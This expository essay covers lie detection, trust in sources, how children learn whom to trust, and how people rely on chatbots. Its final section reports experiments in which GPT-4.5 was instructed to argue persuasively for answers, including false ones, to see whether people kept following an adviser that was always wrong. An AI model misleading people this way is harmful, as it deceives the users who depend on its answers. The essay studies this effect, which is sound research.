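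Part of the reason is that liars show few signs of lying. Of the 46 studies of gaze in Vrij's review, only five found that liars look away more than honest people do, while six found the opposite and 35 found no relationship. Yet in a survey covering 75 countries, 64 per cent of people said that liars look away. Lies tend to be shorter and less plausible than true statements, and a liar's voice tends to differ in pitch, but many of these differences are small.

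Because people lean towards trust, their score also depends on the mix of true and false statements, as it did for the invented class. For example, a listener who believes 64 per cent of true statements and 56 per cent of lies has a d′ of only about 0.2. These figures are invented, but they give the usual result. She is right 54 per cent of the time if half the statements are lies, and 62 per cent of the time if only a tenth are. In experiments by Levine and his colleagues, accuracy also rose with the share of honest statements. Trusting people by default therefore works well among people who are mostly honest.

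Levine thinks that even the 4 points above chance have little to do with skill. He compares the task to a test of 100 true–false questions on which almost everyone scores about 55. Ten of the questions may be so easy that anyone can answer them and the other 90 so hard that everyone has to guess, though the same scores would result if every student knew a tenth of the material and guessed the rest. Similarly, a few liars may be so obvious that nearly everybody catches them, while the rest are undetectable. This would explain why, in Bond and DePaulo's data, speakers differed more in how honest they seemed than listeners did in their ability to judge. It would also explain why training and experience in reading behaviour do little to improve accuracy. Police and customs officers are no better at detecting lies than anyone else.

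Some researchers suspect that laboratory studies underestimate how well people detect lies, because participants judge strangers who have little to lose. In *An Idle and Most False Imposition*, the philosopher Joseph Shieber (2023) responds by citing a later analysis that found lies equally hard to detect regardless of the setting or how motivated the liar was. Michaelian points to studies of close relationships, in which people were no better at detecting lies.

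Some of the cues people use also seem to reflect confidence more than honesty. In *Listeners’ perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021) randomly altered the pitch, loudness and speed of made-up words and played 880 pairs of them to 20 French speakers. The listeners chose the voice that sounded more certain in one session and the voice that sounded more dishonest in another. Both judgments depended on the same features. For example, a voice whose pitch fell towards the end of the word sounded both more certain and more honest. An honest doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis may therefore sound less truthful than a well-rehearsed salesman. The study did not test whether listeners' judgments were accurate.

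### Why most testimony is still reliable

Michaelian and Shieber both think these results undermine the claim of Sperber and his co-authors that people could not benefit from communication without being vigilant. Michaelian accepts that people look out for deception, but if they miss most lies, vigilance can't be the main reason why most of what they believe from others is true. He thinks the main reason is that speakers are usually honest, and that vigilance makes a small contribution when somebody behaves so oddly that the listener stops trusting by default and starts to examine what that person says.

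Speakers could be honest because lying is hard, unpleasant and risky. A liar has to invent a consistent story, suppress the truth and keep watching how the listener reacts. Most people also feel bad about lying, and those who get caught lose their reputation. On this account, a listener can safely trust people without being able to detect lies.

In *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013), Sperber replied that the honesty of speakers is largely an effect of vigilance. The disagreement depends partly on what counts as vigilance. Listeners rarely detect a lie as they hear it, but they often find out later from physical evidence or from someone else. Michaelian calls this ordinary sensitivity to evidence and uses "vigilance" only for detection on the spot. But a liar only loses his reputation if his listeners find out, remember who misled them and trust him less afterwards,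 which is close to what Sperber means by vigilance towards a source. Michaelian's figures show that people can't read dishonesty from a face, which doesn't mean that they fail to keep track of who has misled them.

Whichever account is right, the penalty for being caught protects Ruth less online than it would in a village. If she finds out that the capsules don't work, the man loses one customer and can look for another. Michaelian concedes that people often forget where they heard something, and that a strong bias towards trust may have suited small groups better than a world of one-off encounters with strangers. Posts also take almost no effort to write, and a contributor to Cognition and Culture's *'Speaking Our Minds' Book Club* says that signals are likely to be less reliable if only the fear of punishment keeps them honest than if they take a lot of resources to produce, like a peacock's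 tail.

Another reply to Michaelian is that people protect themselves mainly by checking what a speaker says rather than how he looks while saying it. Participants in lie-detection experiments usually can't check what is said, because a stranger is talking about something they know nothing about. Sperber and his co-authors accepted from the start that detecting lies from behaviour is hard. Michaelian objects that comparing a claim with one's other beliefs takes too much effort to happen often. The epistemic Stroop results suggest that noticing a conflict takes very little effort. Working out which of two conflicting claims to believe probably takes more, and people may often not bother.

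Shieber goes further than Michaelian. He accepts that people are vigilant but denies that they are watching for the truth. Part of his evidence comes from several studies in which people looked at photographs of unfamiliar American politicians and said which looked more competent. Their answers predicted election results, and in a similar study even children's answers predicted the winner more than 70 per cent of the time. Faces don't reveal intelligence, so voters seem to choose leaders partly for an irrelevant reason. Shieber suggests that people mostly pay attention to social status, which he thinks would explain why they are keener to talk than to listen. That preference makes little sense if the point of conversation is to gather information.

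These studies show that people will judge competence from a photograph if that is all they have, but not that they would ignore better evidence, such as a record of past mistakes. Shieber's account is more plausible as a description of one common error. The man with the capsules calls himself a doctor because the title impresses people, including those who never ask whether he has earned it.

### What people do with information about a source

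Ruth might read the post more carefully if she knew that the man was selling something. Gierth and Bromme tested this with a table of numbers that most people misread. In their illustration, 98 people who took drug A got better and 49 did not, while 63 people who took drug B got better and 21 did not. Three quarters of the patients recovered with drug B and two thirds with drug A, but many people conclude that A works better because 98 is the largest number.

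Gierth and Bromme showed participants a similar table from an invented study of chocolate milk and memory. Below it was a comment by Martin Neumann, who always drew the wrong conclusion from the numbers. Each participant read that he was a university scientist, a lobbyist for a chocolate milk producer or a spokesman for a public health insurer. He argued for chocolate milk in half of each group and against it in the rest. The participants then said what they thought the numbers showed.

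In the study's regression model, about 54 per cent of participants read the table correctly when the lobbyist argued for his own product, compared with about 33 per cent when he argued against it. The difference was larger among participants who were good with numbers. Those who saw that the lobbyist was wrong also tended to think he meant to deceive, but only when he was defending his product. Participants seem to have reacted to whether the lobbyist's claim served his interests, not just to the word "lobbyist".

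The effect was limited, however. Gierth and Bromme had expected people to be suspicious of the insurer's spokesman when he attacked an unhealthy product, but he made no difference to how they read the table. The result for the lobbyist rests on 107 people and was only moderately strong statistically (p = 0.03 on a one-sided test). Even with a suspicious source, almost half of the participants answered a two-option question wrongly. Of the 507 people who took part, only 58 per cent could say afterwards what Neumann's job was. Gierth and Bromme left the others out of the analysis, so the result describes only people who had noticed the source.

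Gierth and Bromme also describe an earlier experiment in which participants judged whether conclusions followed logically from a survey of a small town. People were better at spotting faulty conclusions from a corrupt politician than from a respected member of the community. The source made no significant difference to how they judged sound conclusions.

People find it harder to ignore a source that is merely useless. In *How does explicit reliability guide choices?*, Ota, Ciston and colleagues (2026) ran five online experiments with 140 people in total. In each round, participants guessed whether the right answer was red or blue after seeing six predictions, each labelled with the chance that its source was correct. The researchers carefully explained beforehand that a source labelled 50 per cent is no better than a coin toss, so a sensible participant would have ignored it.

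In the two experiments where sources were labelled as right 50, 55 or 65 per cent of the time, the useless 50 per cent sources still influenced people's choices about half as much as the 55 per cent sources did. Ota and colleagues estimated that, across the five experiments, people treated the useless sources as if they were right between 54 and 62 per cent of the time. The exact figures depend on an assumption in their statistical model, but the finding that people trusted these sources too much does not. People also made too little use of sources that were usually wrong, although someone who knows that a source is wrong 65 per cent of the time can be right that often by believing the opposite.

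In two of the experiments, participants also rated how much a source had influenced them, and they were partly aware that the useless ones had influenced them. The harm was modest, since people with a stronger bias did significantly worse in only one of the five experiments. The task was also very artificial, with coloured squares instead of people and no reason for anyone to lie. Still, the results suggest that telling Ruth a source is worthless may reduce its influence on her without removing it.

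### How well people judge the news

The psychologist Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, argues that people are more likely to reject good information than to accept bad information. He calls the ability to evaluate information open vigilance, because it has to let in useful information as well as keep out falsehoods. The largest body of relevant evidence comes from experiments in which people rate the accuracy of true and false news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combines results from 67 papers, covering 194,438 participants from 40 countries. It includes only groups that had received no training or other help.

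People told true news from false news fairly well. On a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), the average rating was 0.60 for true items and 0.36 for false ones. After weighting the studies, Pfänder and Altay put the difference at 1.12 standard deviations, which is large, and people rated true news higher in 298 of the 303 estimates. In the studies for which they had each person's ratings, 80 per cent of participants gave true news a higher average rating than false news.

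People do much better here than at lie detection, probably because false news differs from true news in ways they can see. It tends to be more surprising, sensational and politically slanted. People also have some idea which outlets to trust. In the United States and Europe, ordinary people's ratings of news outlets correlate strongly with those of professional fact-checkers.

Yet Pfänder and Altay found no significant difference in discernment between studies that displayed the source of each item and studies that did not. Perhaps people could already learn most of what they needed from the headlines, or perhaps many did not look at the source, as in the chocolate milk experiment. The studies could also have differed in other ways. Still, people could separate true from false news without seeing where it came from. This is hard to explain if, as Shieber believes, they mainly track the speaker's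 status.

Pfänder and Altay also found that people were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. This agrees with Mercier, but the effect was small, at 0.32 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 to 1, ratings of true items were on average 0.40 from the correct end, and ratings of false items 0.36. About 59 per cent of people leaned towards scepticism and 35 per cent towards credulity. The bias also varied with the rating scale, from 0.51 in studies with a four-point scale to about 0.22 with a yes-or-no question and close to zero with a seven-point scale.

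Politics made a larger difference. People were clearly too sceptical of news that conflicted with their politics (0.58), while for news that suited them the bias was slightly in the other direction and not statistically significant (−0.20). They were about equally good at telling true from false in both cases. The German students in Abendroth and Richter's experiment also applied a stricter standard to unwelcome claims, but they were much more willing to accept false claims that suited them. The difference may come from the material. The students judged claims about science and social policy, while most of the false news in the meta-analysis came from stories that fact-checkers had already debunked.

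Mubashir Sultan and his colleagues found no significant effect of education on how well people in the United States told true news from false. Their meta-analysis, *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, covers 256,337 judgments by 11,561 people and separates this ability from response bias.

All these experiments asked people to judge accuracy, which probably made them more careful than they are when scrolling through a feed. The choice of news matters even more. Three of the papers in Pfänder and Altay's analysis used headlines collected automatically as outlets published them, rather than stories that fact-checkers had already debunked. Participants and fact-checkers, or in one case the researchers themselves, rated the headlines soon afterwards. The 10,170 participants, all in the United States, showed lower discernment than average and were too credulous rather than too sceptical.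 Mercier's claim therefore holds for well-known falsehoods in an experiment, but it may not hold for fresh ones. A post that no fact-checker has seen, like the one about the capsules, is closer to the fresh kind.

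## How children learn whom to trust

The adults in those experiments had decades of practice at judging sources. To learn how this practice starts, psychologists let young children choose between two people who disagree. The results are useful for planning lessons, because children must notice evidence about a source before they can weigh it. The results also suggest that children can tell who knows more some time before they can deal with a liar.

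### The two-informant experiment

Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007) used a typical version of the experiment in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*. A child watches a film of two women at a table, one in a pink shirt and one in yellow. A man puts a brush between them and asks each woman to name it. One says "That's a brush" and the other says "That's a plate". He repeats this with a spoon, a bottle and a doll, and the same woman is right every time while the other is always wrong.

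Then the man brings out something the child has never seen, such as the plastic flapper from a toilet cistern. Before the women speak, the experimenter asks the child which of them she would like to ask about it. One woman then calls it a "fep" and the other a "riff", and the experimenter asks the child which name she thinks is right. The words are also new to the child, so she has little to go on except how well each woman answered before. The experimenter also asks which woman was "not very good" at answering, to see whether the child noticed the difference.

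In 2004, Clément, Koenig and Harris found that preschool children preferred new information from a speaker who had previously been right. *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers* (Koenig and Harris, 2005) compared three- and four-year-olds in three experiments with 119 children. Four-year-olds preferred an accurate speaker to an inaccurate one, but three-year-olds chose no better than chance. Both ages preferred an accurate speaker to one who admitted not knowing the names of objects. Three-year-olds could use some evidence about a speaker, but they seemed to have trouble when the speaker was confidently wrong.

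Pasquini and her colleagues made the task easier to follow. The women stayed in the same seats, the experimenter referred to each by the colour of her shirt, and each named four familiar objects instead of three. The researchers also varied how often each woman was right. The table shows the average percentage of children's choices that favoured the more accurate woman's name for the new object. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

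| Familiar objects named correctly (of 4) | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 against 0 | 67% | 88% |
| 4 against 1 | 68% | 80% |
| 3 against 0 | 50% | 80% |

The three-year-olds now did better than chance, but only when one of the women had made no mistakes. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds mistrust anyone who has made an error, while four-year-olds keep track of who makes more of them. The first experiment is weak evidence for this, because it had only about 20 children of each age and the differences between its three conditions were not significant. A second experiment with 57 other children supports the conclusion. When both women had made mistakes, three-year-olds again did no better than chance, but four-year-olds preferred names from a woman who had been right three times out of four to names from a woman who had been right once.

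Children don't seem to need much insight into other minds to do this. Pasquini and her colleagues also showed each child a crayon box with birthday candles inside and asked what a friend who had never seen the box would expect to find. Eighteen children got every question of this kind wrong, which suggests they didn't yet understand mistaken beliefs. These children still favoured the more accurate of the two women when she had a perfect record.

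The age at which children succeed also depends on what they are asked. Sobel and Finiasz (2020), in *How Children Learn From Others*, analysed 63 papers on word learning with 6,525 participants. Even the youngest groups tended to accept the word of the person who had been right before, but the understanding that this is a good person to ask developed more with age. A teacher who asks small children "Who would you ask?" may therefore underestimate how selectively they learn.

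### Accuracy against familiarity and niceness

Outside the laboratory, children mostly learn from people they know and like. Corriveau and Harris (2009), in *Choosing your informant*, tested whether mistakes could outweigh familiarity by pairing children's own preschool teacher with a stranger. Four-year-olds at first preferred to ask the teacher, but they switched to the stranger after hearing the teacher misname familiar objects and the stranger name them correctly. Similarly, in an experiment by Jaswal and Neely, described by Corriveau, Meints and Harris (2009), three- and four-year-olds trusted an adult more than a child until the adult made mistakes and the child did not.

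Niceness may outweigh expertise when young children decide whom to trust. *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (Tong, Wang and Danovitch, 2020) pooled 88 experiments with children aged three to six. The children tended to trust the more knowledgeable of two informants, and also the one with more appealing social characteristics. Both effects were medium to large. In one study where the two conflicted, preschoolers accepted claims from nice non-experts more often than from mean experts.

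That choice may be reasonable, since a mean expert may know the answer and not want to share it. But children also expect nice people to be knowledgeable and knowledgeable people to be nice, so they may be treating competence and benevolence as a single quality. If the man who sells Ruth her capsules were friendly enough, she might likewise assume he was knowledgeable.

### Why three-year-olds believe liars

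Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, separated three abilities that a child needs to cope with a deceiver. Children preferred people who mean well by age three, but only at four did they understand that what a liar says is false. At around four they also began to recognise a lie when they knew only that the speaker wanted to deceive them, and they kept improving at this until about age six.

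To test the second ability, the experimenter hid a sweet under one of two cups. A puppet looked under both, so the child could see that it knew where the sweet was. The experimenter warned the child that the puppet was a "big liar" who always told lies, and the puppet then pointed to a cup. Four-year-olds had always followed the puppet before the warning, but after it they chose the other cup about 77 per cent of the time. Three-year-olds followed the puppet even after the warning.

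Three-year-olds learn little from being tricked. In an experiment by Couillard and Woodward, children looked for a sticker under one of two bowls while a woman pointed to the empty one. She was openly competing with them, and the experimenter described her as "tricky". After each of ten rounds the children saw where the sticker had been, but the three-year-olds never learned to choose the other bowl. They did better when she marked a bowl with an object instead of pointing at it.

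In *Gullible's travel*, Mascaro and Morin (2014) consider three explanations for why small children trust what they are told. Children might lack the self-control to resist it, they might not understand that a statement can be false, or they might expect people to be honest. Mascaro and Morin favour the last. Two-year-olds already contradict what others say and joke by calling things by the wrong name, so they have some grasp of falsehood. Three-year-olds can reject a confident statement that conflicts with what they see or remember. Their trust is most striking when they have only one informant and would have to infer the opposite of what she conveys.

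Mascaro and Morin also note that three-year-olds playing hide-and-seek announce where they are going to hide, or hide in full view of the seeker. They seem to miss chances to deceive as well as the risk of being deceived. Their trust may be specific to people. *Living in a digital ecology* reports that three- and four-year-olds trusted robots and voice assistants less after they made errors, but generally kept trusting humans who had been wrong.

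Evidence is mixed on whether self-control helps children resist deception. Mascaro and Morin cite five studies that found no robust link. But *The Development of Selective Trust* (Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy, 2018) describes others in which the children who learned to ignore an unreliable informant were older or had better self-control. Self-control and the expectation of honesty could both matter, since a child who expects people to be honest has a stronger impulse to believe them and so needs more self-control to doubt them.

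### Working out knowledge and intent together

A wrong answer can come from ignorance or from a wish to mislead. Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, built a mathematical model of a child who considers both while also trying to learn the right answer. The model assumes that a knowledgeable informant believes the correct label and that an ignorant one believes a label picked at random. A helpful informant chooses the label most likely to make the child share her belief, and an unhelpful one does the reverse. The child hears only the label and reasons backwards with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence:

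P(answer, knowledge, intent | label) ∝ P(label | answer, knowledge, intent) × P(answer) × P(knowledge) × P(intent)

The left-hand side is the probability of each combination of right answer, knowledge and intent after the child hears the label. It is proportional (∝) to how likely the label is under that combination, multiplied by the priors, which are the probabilities the child gave each part beforehand. If the child already knows that the object is a brush, she learns only about the speaker from the label.

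Suppose every object has two possible names, and a speaker gives the wrong name for four objects in a row that a child knows. An ignorant guesser is wrong half the time, so the probability of four errors is (½)⁴, or about 0.06. For a deceiver who knows the names and gives the wrong one 90 per cent of the time, the probability is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. A helpful expert who slips 10 per cent of the time would make four errors in a row only once in 10,000 tries, so the child can practically rule out that explanation. A deceiver is about ten and a half times as likely as a guesser to make these four errors.

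What the child should conclude still depends on how common she thought deceivers were.

| Guessers for every deceiver, in the child's view | Chance that this speaker is a deceiver | Chance that her next answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 13% |
| 10 | 51% | 30% |
| 50 | 17% | 43% |

All three children have seen the same four errors. The first should be nearly certain that the speaker is deceiving her and should choose the other name next time. The third should attribute the errors to unlucky guessing and treat the next answer as about as reliable as a coin toss. A child who thinks deceivers are very rare can therefore reasonably fail to suspect a trick even after somebody misleads her repeatedly.

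The number of possible answers also affects how much repeated errors reveal about a speaker's intent. With four names to choose from, a guesser is wrong three quarters of the time and makes four errors in a row with a probability of 0.32. The first child's estimate that the speaker is a deceiver then falls from 91 to 67 per cent. Repeated errors are stronger evidence of bad intent when an honest guess would often be right, as with two cups.

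Shafto and colleagues looked for the priors with which their model best reproduced children's choices in four sets of experiments, including those with the two women, the familiar teacher and the lying puppet. For four-year-olds, the best-fitting prior probability that an informant is helpful was 0.6, and the model's predictions correlated with their choices at 0.82. For three-year-olds it was 0.9, and their prior also took more evidence to change. In the model, a three-year-old starts as if she had seen three actions, 2.7 of them helpful, and a four-year-old as if she had seen one, 0.6 of it helpful. If each then saw four plainly unhelpful actions, the three-year-old would still put the chance of help at 39 per cent (2.7 out of 7) and the four-year-old at 12 per cent (0.6 out of 5).

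This agrees with Mascaro and Morin's view that three-year-olds are trusting rather than incapable. But Shafto and his colleagues themselves made the three-year-olds' prior stronger and gave both ages the same expectation about knowledge, so they built in part of the conclusion that children change their minds about intent and not about knowledge. They also note that three-year-olds may not know what "liar" means, and that the deceiver in their model always lies, whereas a skilled one sometimes tells the truth to gain trust.

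*Parameterizing developmental changes in epistemic trust* (Eaves and Shafto, 2016) applied a similar model to experiments with people from eight months old to adulthood. Reasoning about intent changed clearly with age, but reasoning about knowledge did not change appreciably. This analysis is better evidence than the earlier one because it covered both. But researchers test infants by how long they look at something and older children by what they say, so differences between ages are hard to separate from differences between methods. The model also doesn't explain why three-year-olds do so much worse than four-year-olds at comparing two women who both make mistakes, unless doubts about intent affect that task too.

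### When misplaced confidence starts to count

A good source also knows how likely she is to be right. If Ruth's doctor says "I'm sure" only when she is right and "I'm guessing" when she may be wrong, Ruth can rely on her more than on a doctor who always says she is sure. Psychologists call a speaker well calibrated when her confidence matches her accuracy. Gelpí, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental shifts in children's and adults' use of informant accuracy and calibration*, tested when people start to use calibration to judge a source.

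In their experiments, a machine played music when someone put the right block on it. An informant said which of two blocks worked, claiming either to know or to be guessing. After she left the room, an assistant showed that her block failed six times out of six while the other worked every time. The informant then came back with two new blocks and said she knew which one worked.

Adults trusted an informant less if she had been confident when she was wrong than if she had been guessing. Their odds of choosing the new block she picked were about a third as high. When two informants had both been wrong, one confidently and one while guessing, and then disagreed about new blocks, adults also favoured the one who had guessed.

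Four-year-olds who saw two such informants divided about evenly between them. They had noticed the difference in confidence, since 72 per cent of another group chose the block of an informant who was sure over that of one who was guessing. But they didn't seem to trust the confident informant less for having been sure when she was wrong.

Three-year-olds, who saw one informant at a time, hardly seemed to hold even the error against her. Those who had seen her block fail every time chose it only 15 per cent of the time, so they believed the machine over her. But three-year-olds who had seen evidence against her still accepted her word about the new blocks 80 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for those who had seen no evidence.

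Gelpí and colleagues conclude that people track accuracy first and calibration later. The evidence for the first step is uneven, since a model in which children track neither best fitted the four-year-olds in the new experiment. All the participants were either under five or adults, so the study can't show when in between the change happens. Other research they review gives some idea. Five- and six-year-olds defer to someone who confidently states how many leaves there are on all the trees in the world, but older children defer only when somebody could know the fact, such as how many bones a rabbit has. From about seven, children more often think it is better to learn from people who are modest about what they know.

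A study by Kushnir and Koenig does not fit this timetable. In it, four-year-olds accepted information from someone who had earlier admitted ignorance but not from someone who had been confidently wrong. Children may find it easier to judge someone who admits ignorance without giving an answer than someone who guesses wrong, because the first person has made no error.

### Reasoning or simple cues

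A child could pass many of these tests without thinking about what anyone knows, just by dividing people into good and bad and following the good ones. Hermes and his colleagues call this rule "trust the better". It explains some odd findings, such as that three- to five-year-olds would rather learn new words from a strong person than from a weak one.

Hermes and colleagues describe an experiment in which children saw two people who differed in a single ability, such as strength. The children picked the better one for everything, including naming objects, which has nothing to do with strength. The same children also saw one person who was strong and another who was knowledgeable. Since neither was better overall, the children could not use the quick rule of picking the better person, and they chose the strong person for lifting and the knowledgeable one for naming. The researchers propose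 that children use the quick rule by default and reason more carefully when it fails, provided they have the mental resources and know enough about the abilities involved. They expect adults who are short of time or attention to fall back on such rules too.

Aboody, Huey and Jara-Ettinger (2022), in *Preschoolers decide who is knowledgeable, who to inform, and who to trust*, tested children with two equally accurate informants. They told 64 four- and five-year-olds that one of two puppets had secretly peeked under three cups. One puppet said "There's a hippo under this cup", then lifted the cup and looked. The other lifted the cup and looked before saying the same thing. Both were right about two cups, but only the first had shown that it knew the answer before looking.

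Sixty-nine per cent of the children said that the puppet who spoke before looking had already peeked, and 75 per cent said that he would know what was under the third cup. In a later experiment, the puppets disagreed about that cup, and the experimenter asked 32 other children which animal was there. Three quarters of them believed the puppet who had spoken before looking, although nobody had asked them to think about who knew more.

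It is less clear whether the children understood the limits of what the first puppet knew. When the experimenter swapped the animal under the third cup while both puppets were away, 62.5 per cent still said that the first puppet would know what was there. They may have chosen him because they had to choose somebody, and they did take about two seconds longer to answer than when asked who had peeked. In another version, children could tell one puppet about the swap, and they showed no clear preference for either. Aboody and colleagues accept that this could have several causes, such as wanting to punish the puppet who peeked.

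These results show that children don't simply believe whoever has been right. They could still have learned a slightly better rule, that people who answer without looking already know the answer. The experiments can't fully distinguish using this rule from reasoning about minds. The difference may not matter much to a teacher, because either would help a child ask how a speaker came to know something.

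### What to teach at which age

Training can teach children a skill before the age at which they would start using it on their own. In a study that Mascaro and Morin describe, three-year-olds practised misleading an opponent by turning an arrow, and afterwards could also do it by pointing. But children of the same age learned nothing about resisting deception from ten rounds of losing stickers, so lessons about liars seem a poor use of time before age four. Until then, adults have to protect children by choosing who talks to them. A game for three-year-olds could instead compare someone who is always right about familiar things with someone who is always wrong or says she doesn't know. The game should make clear who said what, since that seemed to help in the experiment with the two women.

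At four and five, children can begin to compare two people who both make some mistakes, and to ask how each of them knows. They can often answer a question like "Did she look?" They can also start to talk about why someone might want to mislead them, although many still miss a lie when the speaker's motive is the only clue. Lessons at this age need to include some nice people who are wrong and some unfriendly people who are right, because otherwise children can succeed just by trusting the people they like.

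Encountering errors may itself encourage children to check claims. Gelpí and her colleagues cite a 2024 study by Orticio and others in which four- to seven-year-olds who had seen detectable inaccuracies did more fact-checking before accepting new claims. Checking is more promising than general suspicion because a child who checks a true claim can end up believing it. Children should also encounter sources that turn out to be right, so that they learn when trust is justified.

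Lessons on calibration probably suit children from about age seven, though no study here has tried to teach it. Pupils could tally how often each of two puppets was right when it said "I'm sure" and how often when it said "I'm guessing", and then decide which puppet to believe the next time both say they're sure.

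## How people judge AI systems and other tools

Ruth measures her blood pressure at home with an electronic monitor. She believes its readings and has never wondered whether it has good intentions. Then she asks a chatbot about the herbal capsules. A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. It uses a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to predict which words come next. Like the monitor, it is a tool, but it replies in sentences, as her doctor would. She could judge it as she judges the monitor or as she judges a person, and either habit can mislead her.

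### Trusting a tool and trusting a speaker

People who rely on a speaker need the speaker to be both competent and benevolent. A blood pressure monitor can be inaccurate, but it has no intentions, so its user only has to consider its competence. An essay from the Prindle Institute (2024), an American ethics centre, discusses why people rely on such tools without question. Someone who sets an alarm clock can forget about it until morning, because she has every reason to expect it to do what she set it to do and nothing else. According to the essay, people's relationship with AI is fundamentally different. Chatbots are less predictable than clocks. When Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked chatbots one question about an investment fund in *The Decision to Verify*, the answers were sometimes right but more often wrong.

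A chatbot's answers also contain few clues to anyone's motives. The man with the capsules revealed his motive by linking to his shop, but a chatbot's answer usually includes no such sign, even though the company that runs it may have something to gain. For example, a shopping assistant could steer customers towards particular products. Ruth therefore has to ask about the company's benevolence, and she will seldom find the answer in the conversation.

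Ruth also can't easily find out how often the chatbot is right. She can compare her blood pressure monitor with the one at the surgery, but people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know, as Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* The results of advice about diet or money take time to appear and have many causes. If Ruth takes the capsules and her blood pressure is lower in three months, the reason may be that she ate less salt. Companies also keep replacing their models. Yazan and colleagues planned to use questions that chatbots had recently got wrong, but found that newer models could answer most of them.

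A chatbot's mistakes can be harder to notice than a person's. Jones and colleagues asked people and GPT-5, a model made by OpenAI, to argue for assigned answers to science questions. Even when the assigned answer was true, people made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations and GPT-5 in about 5 per cent. The people tended to make plain inventions, such as that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. GPT-5 mostly got a detail wrong in an otherwise correct argument. For example, it argued correctly that the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball, but it sometimes made Everest about four times too tall at that scale. Many readers would spot the false claim about Everest's real height, but they would have to do the calculation to find the scaling error. The comparison is based on few GPT-5 errors, which occurred in only 23 conversations, 11 of them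 about the billiard ball.

In *On Trusting Chatbots*, Magnus (2025) reviews the strategies people use to judge more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge.

### Calibrated reliance

Researchers were studying how far people should depend on machines long before chatbots existed. In fields from aviation to medicine, they found that operators often accepted a machine's recommendation without checking it, even when checking would have been easy. A much-cited 2004 review of this work by the engineers John Lee and Katrina See distinguished trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the machine will help a person reach her goals when she can't be certain of the outcome, while reliance is her behavior. The two can differ, as when a tired doctor follows a program she doesn't much trust.

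The aim is calibrated reliance, which means relying on a tool as much as the available evidence of its reliability warrants. People over-rely when they accept wrong answers and under-rely when they reject right ones. In signal detection theory, these errors are called false alarms and misses, respectively. Research on advice from simpler computer systems has found both. Kubsch proposes a closely related idea for single claims, calibrated vigilance, which means scrutinising each claim in proportion to how unreliable it is likely to be.

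Calibrated reliance can mean accepting every answer from a tool that is sometimes wrong. Suppose a tool answers two-option questions and is right 80 per cent of the time, and its user knows nothing about the subject. If she accepts every answer, she will also be right 80 per cent of the time. Matching her acceptance rate to the tool's accuracy, by accepting a random 80 per cent of its answers and taking the opposite of the rest, would lower that to 68 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

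To do better than the tool, she needs some idea of which answers are wrong. If she has time to look up a fifth of the answers and picks them at random, she corrects a fifth of the errors and is right 84 per cent of the time. If she knows where the tool tends to fail, and half of its errors are among the answers she looks up, she is right 90 per cent of the time. She can decide whether to use a tool from how often it is right, but she also needs to know where it goes wrong to choose which answers to check.

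### Advisers that are always wrong

Jones and his colleagues ran four experiments to test whether people notice how reliable an AI adviser is. In the first, 123 American psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They got about half right, no better than guessing.

Each student then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message. The adviser was GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model. The researchers instructed it to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could and allowed it to make false statements. They warned the students that the adviser "may not always be correct" but did not tell them it was an AI.

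The adviser argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions, depending on the student's group. It agreed with the student on two of these questions and disagreed on two, so students could not judge its accuracy by how often it agreed with them. After each conversation, the student answered again and then saw the correct answer (ground-truth feedback). On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the student, and the researchers recorded whether the student switched to its answer.

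The second experiment was the same, except that its 128 students never saw the correct answers. In the third, 420 students were randomly assigned to receive feedback or not. The adviser's task on the fifth question was also much harder. In the first two experiments, students had been unsure about that question, with an average confidence of 21 to 23 per cent. In the third, it was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 per cent on average, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often people switched on the fifth question, including the results for AI advisers in the fourth experiment.

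| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | no | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | yes | 90% | 55% | – |

Students relied less on an adviser that had misled them if they saw the correct answers. Those who did not see the answers were just as likely to believe an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row as one that had been right every time. The gap between 38 and 48 per cent in the third experiment was not statistically significant.

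Feedback didn't always protect students from bad advice. In the first experiment, 61 per cent still sided with an adviser they had just seen fail four times. That figure overstates the adviser's influence, because Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40 per cent of students would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were. Feedback could also mislead students. In the third experiment, 67 per cent of those who had seen the adviser's perfect record gave up a correct answer on its advice, compared with 38 per cent of those who got no feedback. Trusting the adviser was sensible given the evidence they had, but a good record makes a tool's occasional errors more persuasive.

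### Why people didn't learn without feedback

The students did resist many of the false claims. In the third experiment's conversations without feedback, on the first four questions, the adviser persuaded 81 per cent of the students who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 48 per cent when it argued for a falsehood. But its falsehoods didn't lower their trust in it afterwards. Three-year-olds did much the same with the informant whose block failed. Jones and colleagues suggest that students may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

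Ratings in the second experiment fit this explanation. Without feedback, students rated the adviser that had always been right as wrong less often than the other two (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed all three equally. They seem to have had some doubts without acting on them, the gap between trust and reliance that Lee and See described.

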